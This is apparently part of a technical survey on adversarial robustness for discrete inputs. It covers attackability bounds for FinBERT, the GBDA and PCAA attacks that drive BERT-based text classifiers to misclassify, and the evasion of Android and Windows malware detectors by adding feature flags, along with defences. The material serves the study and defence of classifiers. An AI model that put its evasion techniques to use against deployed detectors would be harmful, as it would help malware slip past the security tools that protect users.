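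To use derivatives, they describe small changes to a sentence by a list $u$ of $q$ real numbers, with $u = 0$ for the original. The Jacobian $J_M$ contains the rates at which the target's internal representation moves as $u$ changes, and $J_P$ contains the same rates for the proxy's vector. The attackability index is the largest ratio of squared movements:

$$\lambda^* = \max_{u \ne 0} \frac{\|J_M u\|_2^2}{\|J_P u\|_2^2}.$$

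Suppose one direction moves both models by 1, while a second, independent direction moves the target by 2 and the proxy by only 0.1. The second direction gives $\lambda^* = (2/0.1)^2 = 400$. The attacker can therefore move the target 20 times as far as the proxy registers. (In matrix terms, $\lambda^*$ is the largest generalised eigenvalue of $J_M^\top J_M$ and $J_P^\top J_P$.)

A large movement only matters if it lowers the margin. The target's last layer is linear, so the margin has a fixed weight vector $w$ in the representation space. Write $a = J_M^\top w$ for the gradient of the margin with respect to $u$, and $B = J_P^\top J_P$. The smallest budget at which the linearised margin reaches zero is

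$$Z = \frac{m}{\sqrt{a^\top B^{-1} a}}.$$

This is the first-order radius again, with proxy distance as the norm. Suppose the margin in the example is 2. If $w = (1, 0)$, the margin does not depend on the second direction, and $Z = 2$. If $w = (0.8, 0.6)$, $Z$ is only 0.17. The index alone would give $2/20 = 0.1$ in both cases, because using it alone means assuming that the margin depends on the worst possible direction.

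Comparing the two models also helps with the vanishing softmax derivative, because if both Jacobians shrink by the same factor, that factor cancels in $\lambda^*$ and $Z$. The linearisation error remains, and Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that for small budgets it is at most of order $\eta^2/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $B$. Near a real token, $\beta$ is almost zero, so this bound is useful only for extremely small changes.

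If some direction moves the target but not the proxy, the ratio is infinite. The tests therefore add a small constant to the diagonal of $B$. This makes the results depend somewhat on the choice of coordinates, although the results stayed stable when the constant varied a hundredfold.

### The tests on FinBERT

The target was FinBERT, which classifies financial sentences as positive, negative or neutral. The proxy was a small Sentence-BERT model with the same vocabulary. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari drew 200 sentences that all human annotators had labeled the same way, and kept the 190 that FinBERT classified correctly. They built the continuous changes in two ways.

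The token-mixture construction gives each original token a logit of 20 and then moves all the logits along 32 random directions. A sentence of 20 tokens has about 610,000 logits, so a random direction changes nearly all of them slightly and doesn't correspond to any particular token swap.

The paraphrase construction starts from real rewordings. A paraphrase generator produced usable candidates for 185 of the sentences, with a median of 35 per sentence. Each entry of $u$ corresponds to one paraphrase, and the matching columns of $J_M$ and $J_P$ record how much that paraphrase changes each model's output.

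The classifier-specific quantity $a^\top B^{-1}a$ never exceeded $\lambda^*$. This is a check on the code, since the inequality is a theorem. The median ratio of $\lambda^*$ to $a^\top B^{-1}a$ was about 110 for token mixtures and 30 for paraphrases. A radius based on the index alone would therefore typically be about 11 times too small for token mixtures and 5 times too small for paraphrases, even if the linear model were exact.

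To test linearity, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari moved token mixtures in the direction that should lower the margin fastest. On average, the predicted and true changes agreed up to a budget of about 0.03. Beyond that, the true change was smaller than predicted, because a mixture can never leave the region between the token embeddings. They reduced the logit from 20 to 10 because at 20 the linear range was far too small to compare with any real paraphrase. At a logit of 10, however, the original token makes up only 42% of the starting mixture at each position.

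No generated paraphrase was close enough to qualify at a budget below about 0.25, whereas the linear model for token mixtures was accurate up to 0.03. The experimental set-up describes budgets as fractions of the median distance between a sentence and its paraphrases, but the results give plain numbers. If both numbers use the same scale, no generated paraphrase fell within the range where the token-mixture model was accurate. That doesn't establish how accurate the paraphrase construction is at 0.25, because the 0.03 limit was measured on token mixtures.

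### Why the linear model predicts too many flips

Linearised attackability is the share of sentences for which $Z$ is below the budget. It reached 0.97 in the paraphrase construction, but testing every generated paraphrase showed that at most 0.39 of the sentences had one that changed FinBERT's prediction.

The linear model here gives the exact change in margin for each individual paraphrase, because the columns of its "Jacobians" are finite differences over the whole step from the original to a paraphrase. But it also wrongly allows the attacker to add, subtract and scale up paraphrases.

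Suppose two paraphrases move the proxy's vector by $(0.5, 0.1)$ and $(0.5, -0.1)$, so each is 0.51 away from the original. The first lowers the margin from 2 to 1 and the second raises it to 2.5, so neither changes the prediction. But the linear model predicts a flip at a distance of only 0.27, at a point that corresponds to no sentence. Reaching that point takes 1.35 times the first change minus 1.31 times the second, so the two movements of the proxy almost cancel while their effects on the margin add up.

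Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari attribute the gap between 0.97 and 0.39 partly to this kind of over-prediction and partly to the small number of paraphrases. They also found that $Z$ was always smaller than the distance at which a real paraphrase changed the prediction, and they link this to the flattening seen with token mixtures. In the paraphrase construction, there is a simpler reason. Every paraphrase is one of the linear model's options, so the model's best flip can't be farther away than the nearest real one. (The small constant added to $B$ and flips to the third class can cause exceptions.)

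They recommend using $Z$ to rank sentences by vulnerability rather than to measure distance. Its AUC for predicting whether a sentence has a flip within the median budget was 0.91. In other words, if we randomly pick one sentence with such a flip and one without, $Z$ is lower for the vulnerable one 91% of the time. The rank correlation between $Z$ and the distance to the nearest flip was 0.58.

These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because calculating $Z$ here requires running FinBERT on every paraphrase, which already shows which paraphrases flip the prediction. A fairer test would compute $Z$ from half of the paraphrases and predict flips among the other half, or use the token-mixture version, which needs no paraphrases. It would also help to know how well the margin alone ranks the sentences.

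The correlation's sample size is also puzzling. The correlation is meant to include only sentences with a flip, and it covers 184, but 39% of 185 is only about 72. Perhaps the 184 includes flips beyond the budgets used in the search.

### What a failed search would have to cover

As with any attack, a failed search rules out only the paraphrases it tested. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a covering condition under which failure rules out more than that. Every point within proxy distance $\eta - \delta$ of the original must have a tested candidate within $\delta$ of it. If this condition holds, failure rules out any flip up to a budget of $\eta - 2\delta$ in the linear model.

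The proof starts from the most harmful point at distance $\eta - \delta$. Some tested candidate lies within $\delta$ of that point, so the candidate's effect on the margin is smaller than the point's by at most the effect of a step of length $\delta$. With $\eta = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a search that finds no flip would rule out flips at distances up to 0.4.

The search has to cover a $q$-dimensional ball of radius 0.45 with balls of radius 0.05, one per candidate. This takes at least $9^q$ candidates, because the larger ball has $9^q$ times the volume of each smaller one. A sentence with 35 independent paraphrases has $q = 35$, so the search would need more than $10^{33}$ candidates. Generating more paraphrases doesn't help, because each new one that isn't a combination of the others adds another dimension to cover.

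Two of their other results need fewer assumptions about the arrangement of candidates or fewer candidates, but neither fits ordinary paraphrase generators:

- Random candidates eventually cover the ball if the sampling can reach every part of it. A generator that only produces real sentences leaves gaps between them, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out.
- For one fixed classifier, it is enough to cover the line along which the linearised margin falls fastest. Five well-placed candidates would come within a tenth of the budget of every point on it. But the largest gap between the real paraphrases' positions along this direction was typically 83% of the budget or more.

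Even a perfect cover would only establish robustness in the linear model, and one would still have to bound the linearisation error.

In the FinBERT results, four randomly chosen paraphrases per sentence changed at most about 11% of the predictions. The figure rose to 31% with 25 paraphrases and 39% with all of them. Searching only four therefore missed almost three quarters of the sentences whose predictions the full set could change.

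Testing more sentences doesn't solve this problem. If a search failed on all 190 randomly chosen sentences, we could be 95% confident that the *same search* would succeed on fewer than 1.6% of similar sentences, but a better search might still succeed on most of them.

### Adding up the slope along the whole path

Integrated gradients, which average the slope over a flip, also work when several features change at once. *Robusta* (2021), a method for choosing a classifier's input features, states the formula and credits it to work by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan from 2017. For a path from $x$ to $x'$, the share of feature $j$ is

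$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (x'_j - x_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x + \alpha(x'-x)\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha.$$

As with a single flip, the result is exact, because the chain rule ensures that the shares add up to $f(x') - f(x)$ as long as the function has no jumps.

For instance, the swap to the distant token at $(3, -2)$ had an estimated effect of 8 on the loss. If the true change is $2x - y + 2(x^2+y^2)$, the slope along the path is $8 + 52\alpha$, which averages to the correct value of 34. If the last term has a minus sign, the slope is $8 - 52\alpha$, which averages to −18, again the correct value. A single gradient computed halfway along the path would also be enough in both cases, because the functions are quadratic.

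Integrated gradients can also detect interactions between flags. The margin $0.5 - x_1x_2$ has a gradient of zero at $(0,0)$, but flipping both flags changes the prediction. On the straight path to $(1,1)$, both slopes equal $-\alpha$, so each flag gets a share of −1/2. The shares sum to −1, which is the correct change in the margin.

However, we had to choose the destination input first, and running the model on it would have given the exact change with less computation, as it does for a single flip. The method doesn't identify which other inputs to try, so it doesn't give a robustness radius.

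The shares are also less certain than their sum. If we flip $x_1$ first and then $x_2$, the first flag gets a share of 0 and the second gets −1. Even on the straight path, the margin's values at valid inputs don't determine the shares. Adding $c\,x_1(1-x_1)\,x_2$ to the margin leaves it unchanged at every valid input, but moves $c/6$ from one flag's share to the other's.

Integrated gradients are more useful for finding features that a classifier relies on too heavily. *Robusta* first attacks an input, then scores how robust a set of features is from the shares that integrated gradients assign along the path from the input to its attacked version. The score therefore depends on how good the attack was.

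In *Attack-free Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Robustness on Categorical Data*, Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024) evaluate robustness on categorical data (discrete inputs) without running an attack. Their measure, Integrated Gradient-Smoothed Gradient (IGSG), evaluates the classifier's decision boundary and its sensitivity to each feature, both of which significantly influence the risk from attacks according to their theoretical analysis. They then add a penalty based on IGSG to the training loss so that the classifier learns to rely less on the features it is most sensitive to.

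Across datasets from several fields, this training gave higher accuracy under attack than the best earlier methods, by about 0.4% to 12.2% on average, with the largest gains on data with many dimensions. This is good evidence that the penalty makes classifiers harder to attack, though accuracy under the attacks tested isn't a certificate that other attacks will fail. The penalty also avoids the computation needed to generate attacks during training.

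### Optimising probabilities and then sampling real inputs

Guo and colleagues treat the mixture weights as probabilities in their Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA). The attack samples each token independently from the weights $\pi$ at its position, so the logits define a probability distribution over texts. GBDA searches for logits that make the classifier's average loss on these texts high.

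If we could compute this average exactly, it would involve only real texts. For flags, it would be the multilinear extension, whose derivatives give the exact effects of single flips. But the number of possible texts is far too large, and choosing a token at random is not a differentiable operation. GBDA therefore uses the Gumbel-softmax:

1. Add random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each logit. Choosing the token with the largest total would be the same as sampling from the softmax probabilities.
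2. Divide the totals by a temperature $T$ and apply a softmax, which gives a mixture instead of a single token.
3. Run the classifier on the mixture, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, and update them.

Suppose "good" has a probability of 0.6 and "bad" 0.4, and the noise happens to be 0.2 for "good" and 1.1 for "bad". The total is then higher for "bad", and the mixture depends on the temperature:

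| Temperature | Weight of "bad" | Slope of this weight with respect to its logit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.993 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | nearly 1 | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ |

A low temperature produces mixtures close to real tokens, but most of the slopes vanish. The exceptions are random draws in which the two totals are almost equal, where the slope can reach $1/(4T)$. Averaging over many draws still gives a useful but noisy gradient.

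A high temperature smooths the gradients but makes the inputs less like text. The loss of a mixture can then differ greatly from the average loss of the texts it represents. For example, when the flag is present with probability 0.3, the sigmoid detector from the discussion of flips has an average score of 0.30, but its score for a flag value of 0.3 is 0.12. The detector with score $1 - e^{-20t}$ also has an average of 0.30, but its score at 0.3 is 0.998.

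GBDA deals with this error at the end by sampling real texts from the optimised distribution and running the classifier on each until one succeeds or it reaches the attempt limit. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some samples fail even after a successful optimisation, because the loss they optimise is an approximation.

GBDA was tested on classifiers built from BERT, GPT-2 and XLM, language models from 2018 and 2019. The attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5% on news articles and from 93.0% to 3.0% on film reviews. A leading search-based attack had reduced accuracy to 10.6% on the same type of news classifier. GBDA also penalises texts that are unnatural or differ too much in meaning from the original, but it relies on other language models to measure both properties. It counts any sampled text that the classifier gets wrong as a success, so some successes may have changed the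 meaning.

*Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to categorical data in general. Its method, PCAA, first released in 2022, must also limit how many features change. Since counting changes isn't differentiable, PCAA penalizes each feature by $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of keeping the original value. This penalty is never smaller than the probability of a change, but it can be much larger. If a feature has a 99% chance of changing, its penalty is 4.6, although it counts as only one change. PCAA therefore draws 100 samples at the end, discards those that change too many features, and tests the rest.

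Xu and colleagues compared PCAA with greedy searches. One selects features by testing changes to them, and the other selects them by their gradients. Both then choose replacements by running the model. Each cell of the table gives the success rate and the average running time:

| Data | Changes allowed | PCAA | Greedy, features chosen by tests | Greedy, features chosen by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
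| Network intrusion | 1 | 60.6%, 6.6 s | 66.1%, 35.4 s | 41.5%, 1.0 s |
| Network intrusion | 5 | 94.6%, 6.5 s | 91.1%, 43.2 s | 82.4%, 4.6 s |
| News, by character | 1 | 47.3%, 9.0 s | 41.2%, 15.3 s | 32.4%, 0.4 s |
| News, by character | 5 | 87.4%, 8.9 s | 86.7%, 15.9 s | 72.3%, 0.9 s |
| Gene sequences | 1 | 64.3%, 1.6 s | 72.1%, 0.9 s | 61.7%, 0.03 s |
| Gene sequences | 5 | 84.7%, 1.4 s | 83.7%, 0.9 s | 80.5%, 0.04 s |

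PCAA has the clearest advantage on the intrusion data, where each of the 20 features has 1,103 possible values. Its running time hardly depends on the number of changes, whereas trying every combination becomes impractical as that number grows. For four changes to a news article, a search through all combinations of the selected features took over five hours on average and succeeded 83.1% of the time. PCAA took nine seconds and succeeded 79.6% of the time.

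But PCAA also misses attacks. With five changes to a gene sequence, the search through combinations succeeded in 90.9% of cases and PCAA in 84.7%, so for at least 6% of the sequences an attack existed but none of PCAA's samples succeeded. The searches are not complete either. With one change to a news article, PCAA beat the search that tests changes, which would be surprising if that search had tried every possible change.

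The speed matters most for adversarial training. Xu and colleagues trained news classifiers on samples from PCAA and report about 10% better robustness than training on HotFlip's attacks gave. On film reviews, allowing stronger attacks during training reduced the success of a separate word-replacement attack on an LSTM from 37.5% to 26.3%, but raised errors on unaltered reviews from 16.1% to 18.4%.

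## What happened when Jacobians were applied to malware features?

Attackers could evade malware detectors effectively by using slopes to rank the missing features they could add to a program, even though a slope describes the effect of a tiny change and adding a feature switches its value from 0 to 1. Slopes were much less useful for showing that a detector is safe, since several defences withstood one gradient-based search and then failed against another.

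### The flags, and which ones an attacker may add

*Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, by Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, sorts the 545,333 flags in the DREBIN data into eight types, according to the string that each flag records:

| Type of string | Number of flags | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware the app asks to use | 4,513 | manifest |
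| Permissions it requests | 3,812 | manifest |
| Its components, such as screens and background services | 218,951 | manifest |
| Intents, used to communicate with other apps | 6,379 | manifest |
| Restricted system functions it calls | 733 | code |
| Permissions it really uses | 70 | code |
| Suspicious system functions it calls | 315 | code |
| Network addresses | 310,447 | code |

(The eight counts add up to 545,220, slightly less than the stated total.) The manifest is a file that lists an app's parts and the permissions the app requests.

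Grosse and colleagues let the attacker add flags but never remove them, so that the malware keeps working. They also allow additions only to the manifest, because they expect changes there not to interfere with what the app does. That leaves about 234,000 flags.

The attack could add at most 20 flags to an app. An average malicious app in the data has 62 flags set, so it would end up with at most 82, just below the upper quartile of 83. But there are about $10^{89}$ ways to choose 20 flags out of 234,000, so nobody can test them all.

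### Adding the flag with the steepest slope

Grosse and colleagues adapted an earlier attack on image classifiers by Papernot and others. Their network outputs the probabilities that an app is "benign" or "malicious". The attack computes the Jacobian of these probabilities at the app's current flags, finds the absent flag with the largest slope towards "benign", and sets it to 1. It then recomputes the Jacobian and repeats. The attack succeeds when the network predicts "benign". It fails after 20 additions, or earlier if none of the permitted flags has a positive slope.

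The two probabilities add up to 1, so one backward pass gives every slope used in the search. Testing each possible addition exactly would take about 234,000 forward passes per round.

"Ideally, we keep this change small", Grosse and colleagues write, because the gradient may change along the way and the step could then lower the benign probability. Pixels allow small steps, but a flag can only increase "by exactly 1". Recomputing the Jacobian after each addition helps choose the next flag but doesn't correct the error within a flip. The search also never checks whether an addition raised the benign probability, so a flag that lowers it stays in and uses up one of the 20 additions.

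### How often it worked

Grosse and colleagues trained networks of different sizes, with different shares of malware in the training batches. They counted how much of the malware that a network had detected got past it after the search. These are some of the results:

| Units per hidden layer | Share of malware in training | Malware that got past | Average additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 0.5 | 84.05% | 11.48 |
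| 200 | 0.4 | 81.89% | 11.52 |
| 200, 200, 200 | 0.1 | 75.41% | 10.50 |
| 200, 200 | 0.4 | 64.01% | 14.84 |
| 10, 10 | 0.4 | 55.88% | 16.12 |
| 50, 50 | 0.5 | 40.97% | 17.64 |
| 200, 10 | 0.4 | 35.31% | 17.79 |

The rates in the paper's results table range from 35% to 84%, although its text gives the range as at least 50% to 84%. Three networks in the table are below 50%. The 50% figure seems to come from the network with layers of 200 and 10 units, which scored 50.07% with one training mix but 35.31% and 36.62% with the other two. Even for the architecture with two layers of 10 units, the rate varied between 56% and 84% depending on the training mix, so these numbers are weak evidence of which design is safer.

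Training a network only on manifest flags was meant as a defence, but it raised the attack's success rate from about 62% to as much as 99%. The attacker could add any flag the network used, and the network no longer had the evidence from the code.

### Why a stopped search is no evidence of safety

If no permitted flag has a positive slope, the search fails. This rules out a helpful addition only if the detector is linear or has some similar property. A concave benign score would be enough, because a concave function never rises above its linearisation. A ReLU network needn't have any such property.

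Take a detector with two absent flags and this margin for "malicious":

$$m(x_1,x_2) = 1 + 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

With neither flag set, the margin is 1 and the ReLU is off. Both slopes are +0.5, so each flag seems to make the app look more malicious, and the search stops before adding anything. But adding both flags turns the ReLU on and lowers the margin to −2, so the detector calls the app benign. Testing each flag on its own would also have missed this, because adding either one alone raises the margin to 1.5. A slope can also have the wrong sign even for flipping its own flag, as with the one-flag detectors earlier.

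Stopping at 20 additions proves no more, because the search has tried at most 20 of the possible lists. For the network with the 35.31% rate, most failures probably did hit this limit. If its average of 17.79 additions includes the failed attempts, they must have used at least 16.6 additions on average. (If the average covers only successes, it says nothing about why the others failed.)

### Are the slopes better than chance?

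A high success rate doesn't show that the Jacobian helped the attack, since the detector might be so fragile that adding any 20 features would evade it. Choosing the features at random instead of by their Jacobian ranking would test this.

Stokes, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Attack and Defense of Dynamic Analysis-Based, Adversarial Neural Malware Classification Models*, compared two ways of choosing which features of a Windows program to change. Their detector uses 50,000 flags that describe what a program does when it runs in an emulator. They changed one flag at a time, either adding flags that point to "benign" or removing flags that point to "malicious". They chose either the eligible flag with the steepest slope or a random eligible flag. Choosing the steepest slope fooled the detector more often for the same number of changes, though they show the results only as charts. The random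 choices also used the Jacobian, because its sign determined which way each flag pointed. The comparison therefore tests whether using the size of the slope works better than using its sign alone.

Podschwadt and Takabi (2019), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, repeated these attacks on two collections of Android apps, with at most 25 changes per app. For the DREBIN data they kept only the 500 most informative flags. The other collection, APDS, has 330 permission flags. The table shows how much malware went undetected:

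| Changes | DREBIN, 500 flags | APDS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6% | 11.7% |
| Additions, steepest slope first | 32.8% | 100% |
| Additions, random | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Removals, steepest slope first | 25.4% | 100% |
| Removals, random | 24.7% | 100% |

The ranking matters a great deal when adding flags but makes almost no difference when removing them. This is probably because an app has few flags set, so 25 random removals can take out most of the ones that mark it as malware, whereas 25 random additions cover only about 5% of the 500 flags.

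The 33% on DREBIN is lower than almost every rate that Grosse and colleagues found. Podschwadt and Takabi suggest that cutting the list to 500 flags left the attack with fewer flags to add. The successful attacks needed only 1.89 additions on average, so a few very useful flags seem to have determined whether an attack succeeded. The 100% on APDS is less impressive than it looks because the collection has only 398 apps, and about 50 malicious ones were in the test set.

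Li, Li and colleagues (2020) made a third comparison, using 10,000 DREBIN flags and 800 malicious apps, in *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware*. An undefended network detected 96.6% of the unaltered malware and 100% after random changes, which apparently made the apps look more suspicious. It detected none of the apps after they were altered using Grosse and colleagues' search.

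So the slopes carry information about the effect of changing a flag from 0 to 1, at least for choosing among thousands of absent flags. This fits the word-swap results, where a poor estimate of an effect's size could still produce a useful ranking.

### Rounding and bit-by-bit methods

Another option is to treat flags as continuous at first. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues, 2018) compared four methods on Windows programs, each represented by 22,761 flags, one for each system function a program might call. All four may only add flags.

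Two of the methods let each flag take values between 0 and 1. They move every flag by 0.02 in the direction that raises the detector's loss, recompute the gradient, and repeat this for 50 steps, just enough to move a flag from 0 to 1. They then round each flag to 0 or 1. Deterministic rounding uses one threshold for all flags, while randomised rounding draws a new threshold for each.

The other two stay on valid lists of flags throughout. One sets many bits per step, namely all those whose slope is at least the root-mean-square slope. The other sets only the bit with the largest slope. Al-Dujaili and colleagues also trained a detector against each method and tested all the detectors against all the methods. The table gives the percentage of malware that went undetected:

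| Detector trained against | No attack | Fixed rounding | Random rounding | Many bits | One bit | Grosse's search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.1 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 | 99.7 |
| Fixed rounding | 6.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 27.4 | 99.2 |
| Random rounding | 5.7 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 35.0 |
| Many bits | 7.6 | 39.6 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 68.4 |
| One bit | 7.6 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.8 | 7.9 | 98.6 |
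| Grosse's search | 14.0 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 37.5 | 14.1 | 15.6 |

Every detector does well against the method it trained on. The detector trained on fixed rounding misses only 6.4% of malware altered by that method but 99.2% of malware altered by Grosse's search, so a test with fixed rounding alone would be misleading. Training on random rounding gave the best overall protection, perhaps because it produced the widest variety of altered programs.

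The first row contains a puzzle. The one-bit method and Grosse's search both add the flag with the steepest slope, but their success rates are 41.7% and 99.7%. One uses the slope of the loss and the other the slope of the benign output. That can't explain the gap. If $F_0$ is the benign probability, the loss for a malicious program is $-\log(1 - F_0)$, and its gradient is

$$\frac{\nabla F_0}{1 - F_0}.$$

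This is the gradient of $F_0$ multiplied by a positive number, so both methods rank the flags in the same order.

A more likely cause is that the one-bit method, as published, looks for the best flip among *all* flags, including those already set in the original program. If the best flip is a removal, the rule against removals undoes it, so the method picks the same flip again in every remaining step. Grosse's search avoids this because it only considers absent flags. Podschwadt and Takabi found a similar gap (12.7% against 32.8% on DREBIN). Li and colleagues describe the one-bit method as choosing only among absent flags, and in their tests the two methods gave nearly identical results. The one-bit method's weak results are therefore probably not evidence against the Jacobian.

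Rounding a continuous attack to binary flags can make it fail. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) measured this problem on Android apps with 10,000 flags. Suppose a continuous attack fools the detector by moving 100 flags from 0 to 0.2. Rounding at 0.5 returns them all to 0, which undoes the attack. Rounding each flag up with a probability of 20% sets about 20 of them to 1, but not necessarily the useful ones.

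Their alternative sorts the flags by how far the continuous attack moved them, sets them one at a time in that order, and runs the detector after each until it predicts "benign". The table compares this with the better of the two simpler kinds of rounding. The Carlini and Wagner attack minimises the L2 length of the change, which tends to spread it over many flags, while the attack called σ-zero tries to change few flags:

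| Detector | Carlini–Wagner, simple rounding | Carlini–Wagner, ordered rounding | σ-zero, simple rounding | σ-zero, ordered rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 49.45% | 100% | 94.88% | 100% |
| Trained against random rounding | 26.10% | 68.36% | 78.64% | 85.95% |
| Trained against a mixture of attacks | 37.18% | 65.37% | 81.31% | 92.56% |
| PAD-SMA, a combined defence | 8.25% | 36.82% | 69.91% | 79.64% |

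Most of PAD-SMA's apparent strength in the first column came from the choice of attack and rounding, so an evaluator who used that column would wrongly conclude that PAD-SMA stops more than 90% of attacks.

### Training for small steps

To limit how much an attack can change the loss, Li and colleagues use the first-order estimate for small changes and a local Lipschitz bound for large ones, which include any flip of a feature.

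One of their defences nevertheless relies on the first-order estimate. It trains the network on slightly altered flag values, which needn't correspond to any real app, so that small perturbations hardly affect the loss. The defender can use it without knowing which changes an attacker can make. Here is how much malware different networks detected when the attacker knew everything about them:

| Network | Many bits | One bit | Grosse's search |
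|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on small perturbations | 91.50% | 16.63% | 16.63% |
| Trained on valid changes | 97.00% | 61.13% | 60.75% |
| Five networks with several defences | 97.50% | 91.75% | 91.75% |

The network trained on small perturbations looks nearly as good as the others against the many-bits method, but it misses five out of six malicious apps when the attacker adds one flag at a time. Li and colleagues suspect gradient masking, and they have good evidence. When they computed the many-bits attack on a different network and tried the results on this one, detection fell to 71.13%. An attack computed on a different network uses less information about this one, so it shouldn't work better unless this network's own gradients are misleading.

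Stokes and colleagues make a similar argument for distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the first one's softened probabilities. They show that the softening makes the derivatives smaller and conclude that the network is less sensitive to adversarial changes. This doesn't follow for whole flips, since flipping a flag with a small slope can still have a large effect. Distillation did lower the success of their slope-based attacks, but this could be only because smaller slopes made the useful flags harder to find. Podschwadt and Takabi found that distillation added no robustness to their detector.

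### From a list of flags to a working program

All the rates so far are for changed lists of flags, but an attacker needs a program that produces such a list, still works, and doesn't look suspicious.

In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) explain why this is hard. In general, there is no formula for turning a list of flags back into a program, and the step that extracts flags from a program has no derivative, so gradients can't be carried back from the flags to the program. They name four things an attack has to specify: which changes to the program are available, what behaviour must survive, whether the result looks plausible to a human analyst, and whether it withstands ordinary clean-up before classification. They consider the manifest additions of Grosse and colleagues weak on the last criterion, because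 a defender could detect and ignore permissions that an app requests but never uses.

Changing a program to set one flag often sets others too, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. Suppose an app has a margin of 1 and setting one flag lowers it by 1.5. That flag alone would bring the margin to −0.5, and the app would evade detection. But if the working version also sets three other flags that each raise the margin by 0.4, the total change is only −0.3 and the detector still catches the app. The side effects could just as well have helped the attacker. They don't follow the gradient, and it is usually impossible to calculate their effect in advance.

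Pierazzi and colleagues prove that if a working program can evade the detector, some permitted list of flags can too. A proof that no permitted list evades detection would therefore also rule out evasion by working programs, as long as "permitted" includes every side effect. The converse, that an evasive list guarantees an evasive program, needs the much stronger condition that the attacker can turn every permitted list into a working program.

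A limit on the number of flags an attacker can flip may not constrain changes to a program much, because one piece of added code can set many flags at once. Pierazzi and colleagues tested this on 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. They attacked the original DREBIN detector, which is linear, and a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly. Spreading the weights reduces the largest one, which is the dual norm for an L1 budget, so an attacker has to flip more flags. They evaded both detectors by adding code from harmless apps, usually within minutes per app. The slope of a linear detector gives the exact effect of every flip, so there was no linearisation error, and the remaining difficulty was building the programs.

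There is little evidence that altered apps still work. Li and colleagues used an Android emulator to run ten apps altered by one of their attacks, which could both add and remove flags. Five didn't run, but two of those hadn't run before the changes either, so the attack broke three of eight working apps. Success rates measured on lists of flags may therefore overstate what an attacker can achieve. Stokes and colleagues didn't alter any programs and assumed that whenever the attack removed a flag, a malware author could find another way to achieve the same effect.

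### Evaluations since 2025

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi tested eight detectors with a new attack that combines their ordered rounding with a smooth approximation of the number of flips:

$$\sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.001$, for example, moving a flag by 0.1 counts as 0.91 of a flip. The attack therefore gains little by spreading small changes over many flags, and its continuous solutions lose less when rounded.

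By flipping fewer than ten flags, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against the undefended network and four defences that add a second detector to spot altered apps. It always succeeded within 20 flips. Two adversarially trained networks were harder to fool when the attack could flip only a few flags, but it succeeded in 99.45% and 96.62% of cases when it could flip any number.

The strongest defence was PAD-SMA, which combines adversarial training with a second detector. In an earlier evaluation, 15 gradient-based attacks with no limit on the number of changes each succeeded less than 16.55% of the time. The new attack succeeded 36.34% of the time with fewer than ten flips, 89.79% with up to 50, and 94.56% with no limit.

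In the same tests, two older attacks also reached about 80% against PAD-SMA with 10,000 steps, tuned settings and ordered rounding, so the new attack isn't the main reason for the jump. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi criticise earlier evaluations for using few steps and the same settings for every defence. The two evaluations may differ in other ways, such as which flags could change, but a gap this large suggests that the earlier searches stopped too soon. The new study changed only lists of flags, so it doesn't show how many of the attacks would still succeed in working apps.

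Some tests now cover both changed flags and altered apps. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues describe a contest with a track for each. To enter the first, a detector must raise false alarms on at most 1% of harmless apps, which excludes the trivial defence of calling everything malware. The organisers measure how much malware it still detects after 0, 25, 50 and 100 flag changes. In the second track, designers may choose their own features, and the attack alters apps so that at most 100 features change. Herzog and colleagues' 2026 attack also modifies programs, by transplanting code from harmless apps.

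These evaluations are still searches, so a better search could find more. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) instead defines a detector as robust if, whenever it detects a program, it also detects every version that the attacker's permitted changes can produce. It proves that monotonic models, whose scores can move in only one direction as a feature increases, can lead to detectors with this property. The proof doesn't depend on the slope at any particular app.

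## Which robustness bounds do hold for discrete inputs, and at what cost?

A valid bound for discrete inputs has to cover every input the attacker may produce, including those a whole flip or swap away. We can get one by enclosing these inputs in a continuous region and bounding the network over the whole region, or by searching the inputs themselves, with a guarantee about the ones the search skips. Both approaches work, but most proofs cover small or simplified models.

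### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) works through a network one layer at a time and computes a range for each unit. The range contains the unit's value for every input in a box.

Suppose a word has the embedding (1, 0.5), and the attacker may replace it with a synonym at (0.8, 0.9) or (1.2, 0.6). In the smallest box that contains all three words, $x_1$ runs from 0.8 to 1.2 and $x_2$ from 0.5 to 0.9. Take a network with two hidden units and the margin

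$$m = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + 0.2.$$

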